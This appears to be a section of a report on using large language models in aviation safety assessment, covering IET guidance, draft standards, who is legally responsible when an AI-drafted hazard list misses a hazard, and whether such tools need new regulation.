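### Guidance from engineers and standards bodies

The IET, the British professional body, comes closest to advising on the use of AI in hazard meetings. In its 2024 guidance, it notes that AI discovery tools could prompt a team and broaden its shared understanding of the system, a role that leaves the analysis to people. The IET also suggests inviting a data scientist if the system under analysis contains AI, because other participants may not know how AI fails.

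The guidance has no legal force. The IET intends it to complement regulations and standards, and warns that following it alone may not be enough to comply with the law. In 2024 the IET found no general agreement on what process would be enough to assure the safety of AI. It recommends caution where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

Two standards in preparation could fill part of the gap. The draft ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026). The draft builds on an earlier report whose topics include using AI to design and develop safety functions. Because it is a general standard for many industries, an aviation authority would have to accept it before a manufacturer could rely on it for certification. Aviation's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026.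 It covers aviation products that contain AI, so it will probably help the maker of an AI-based traffic detector more than an analyst using an AI drafting tool.

### Who answers for a missed hazard

An applicant for a type certificate remains responsible for its safety assessment when it uses an LLM. American certification rules require the applicant to show that the aircraft complies and to certify that it has shown this. If an LLM omits the hazard "loss of braking without a warning" and nobody notices, the manufacturer has submitted an incomplete assessment. The manufacturer can't transfer its responsibility to the company that made the model. FAA approval doesn't remove that responsibility either, although investigators might also ask why the FAA's reviewers missed the gap.

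In operations, Part 5 requires each company to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations, controls its money and staff, and is ultimately responsible for its safety performance. An airline would be as responsible for a pattern in crew reports that its AI tool missed as for one that its analysts missed. The executive therefore has a reason to ask how the tool was tested, but may not have the technical knowledge to judge the answer.

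The manufacturer is legally responsible, but internal investigators may well ask why the engineer who signed the review approved a list with a hazard missing. If the company allowed too little time for the review, it is more useful to ask who set the schedule.

The tool's supplier might also face a claim for damages, particularly in Europe. The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured in an accident would have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury. That would be difficult, because a manufacturer's review, an authority's approval and perhaps years of service would have come between the defect and the injury. A claim against the supplier would not relieve the manufacturer of its own duties.

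### Does AI hazard analysis need its own rules?

The argument against new rules is that a manufacturer must already show that its aircraft is safe, whether its hazard list came from a workshop, a spreadsheet or an LLM. Strict rules for AI alone could also push a company back to a manual analysis that misses more hazards. Rules on technology also date quickly. Seven months after EASA proposed specifications for Levels 1 and 2, its concept paper already covered Level 3 and other kinds of AI.

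The weakness of this argument is that the existing system depends on people noticing errors, and when a hazard is missing, an authority has no entry to question. The manufacturer doesn't appear to have a specific duty to disclose that AI wrote the first draft. A reviewer who knew that AI had written it might search for hazards independently instead of assuming that a full team had already done so.

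Many manufacturers using the same model may all omit the same hazard. No single company can manage this risk, because each sees only its own hazard list. Existing duties deal poorly with it because they apply to one company at a time. An authority that knew which tools manufacturers used could compare incidents across fleets and warn all the manufacturers.

Requiring full qualification for every use of an LLM would be excessive, since a tool that only adds suggestions to a finished human list can do little harm. A narrower rule seems easier to justify, such as asking manufacturers to disclose where they used AI, keep the prompts and original drafts, and explain who searched independently for missing failure conditions that might be hazardous or catastrophic. An authority could put much of this in guidance, which is quicker to revise than regulation. EASA's principle on verified output would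 be a good starting point, provided the agency makes clear that approving every entry in a draft list does not verify that the list is complete.
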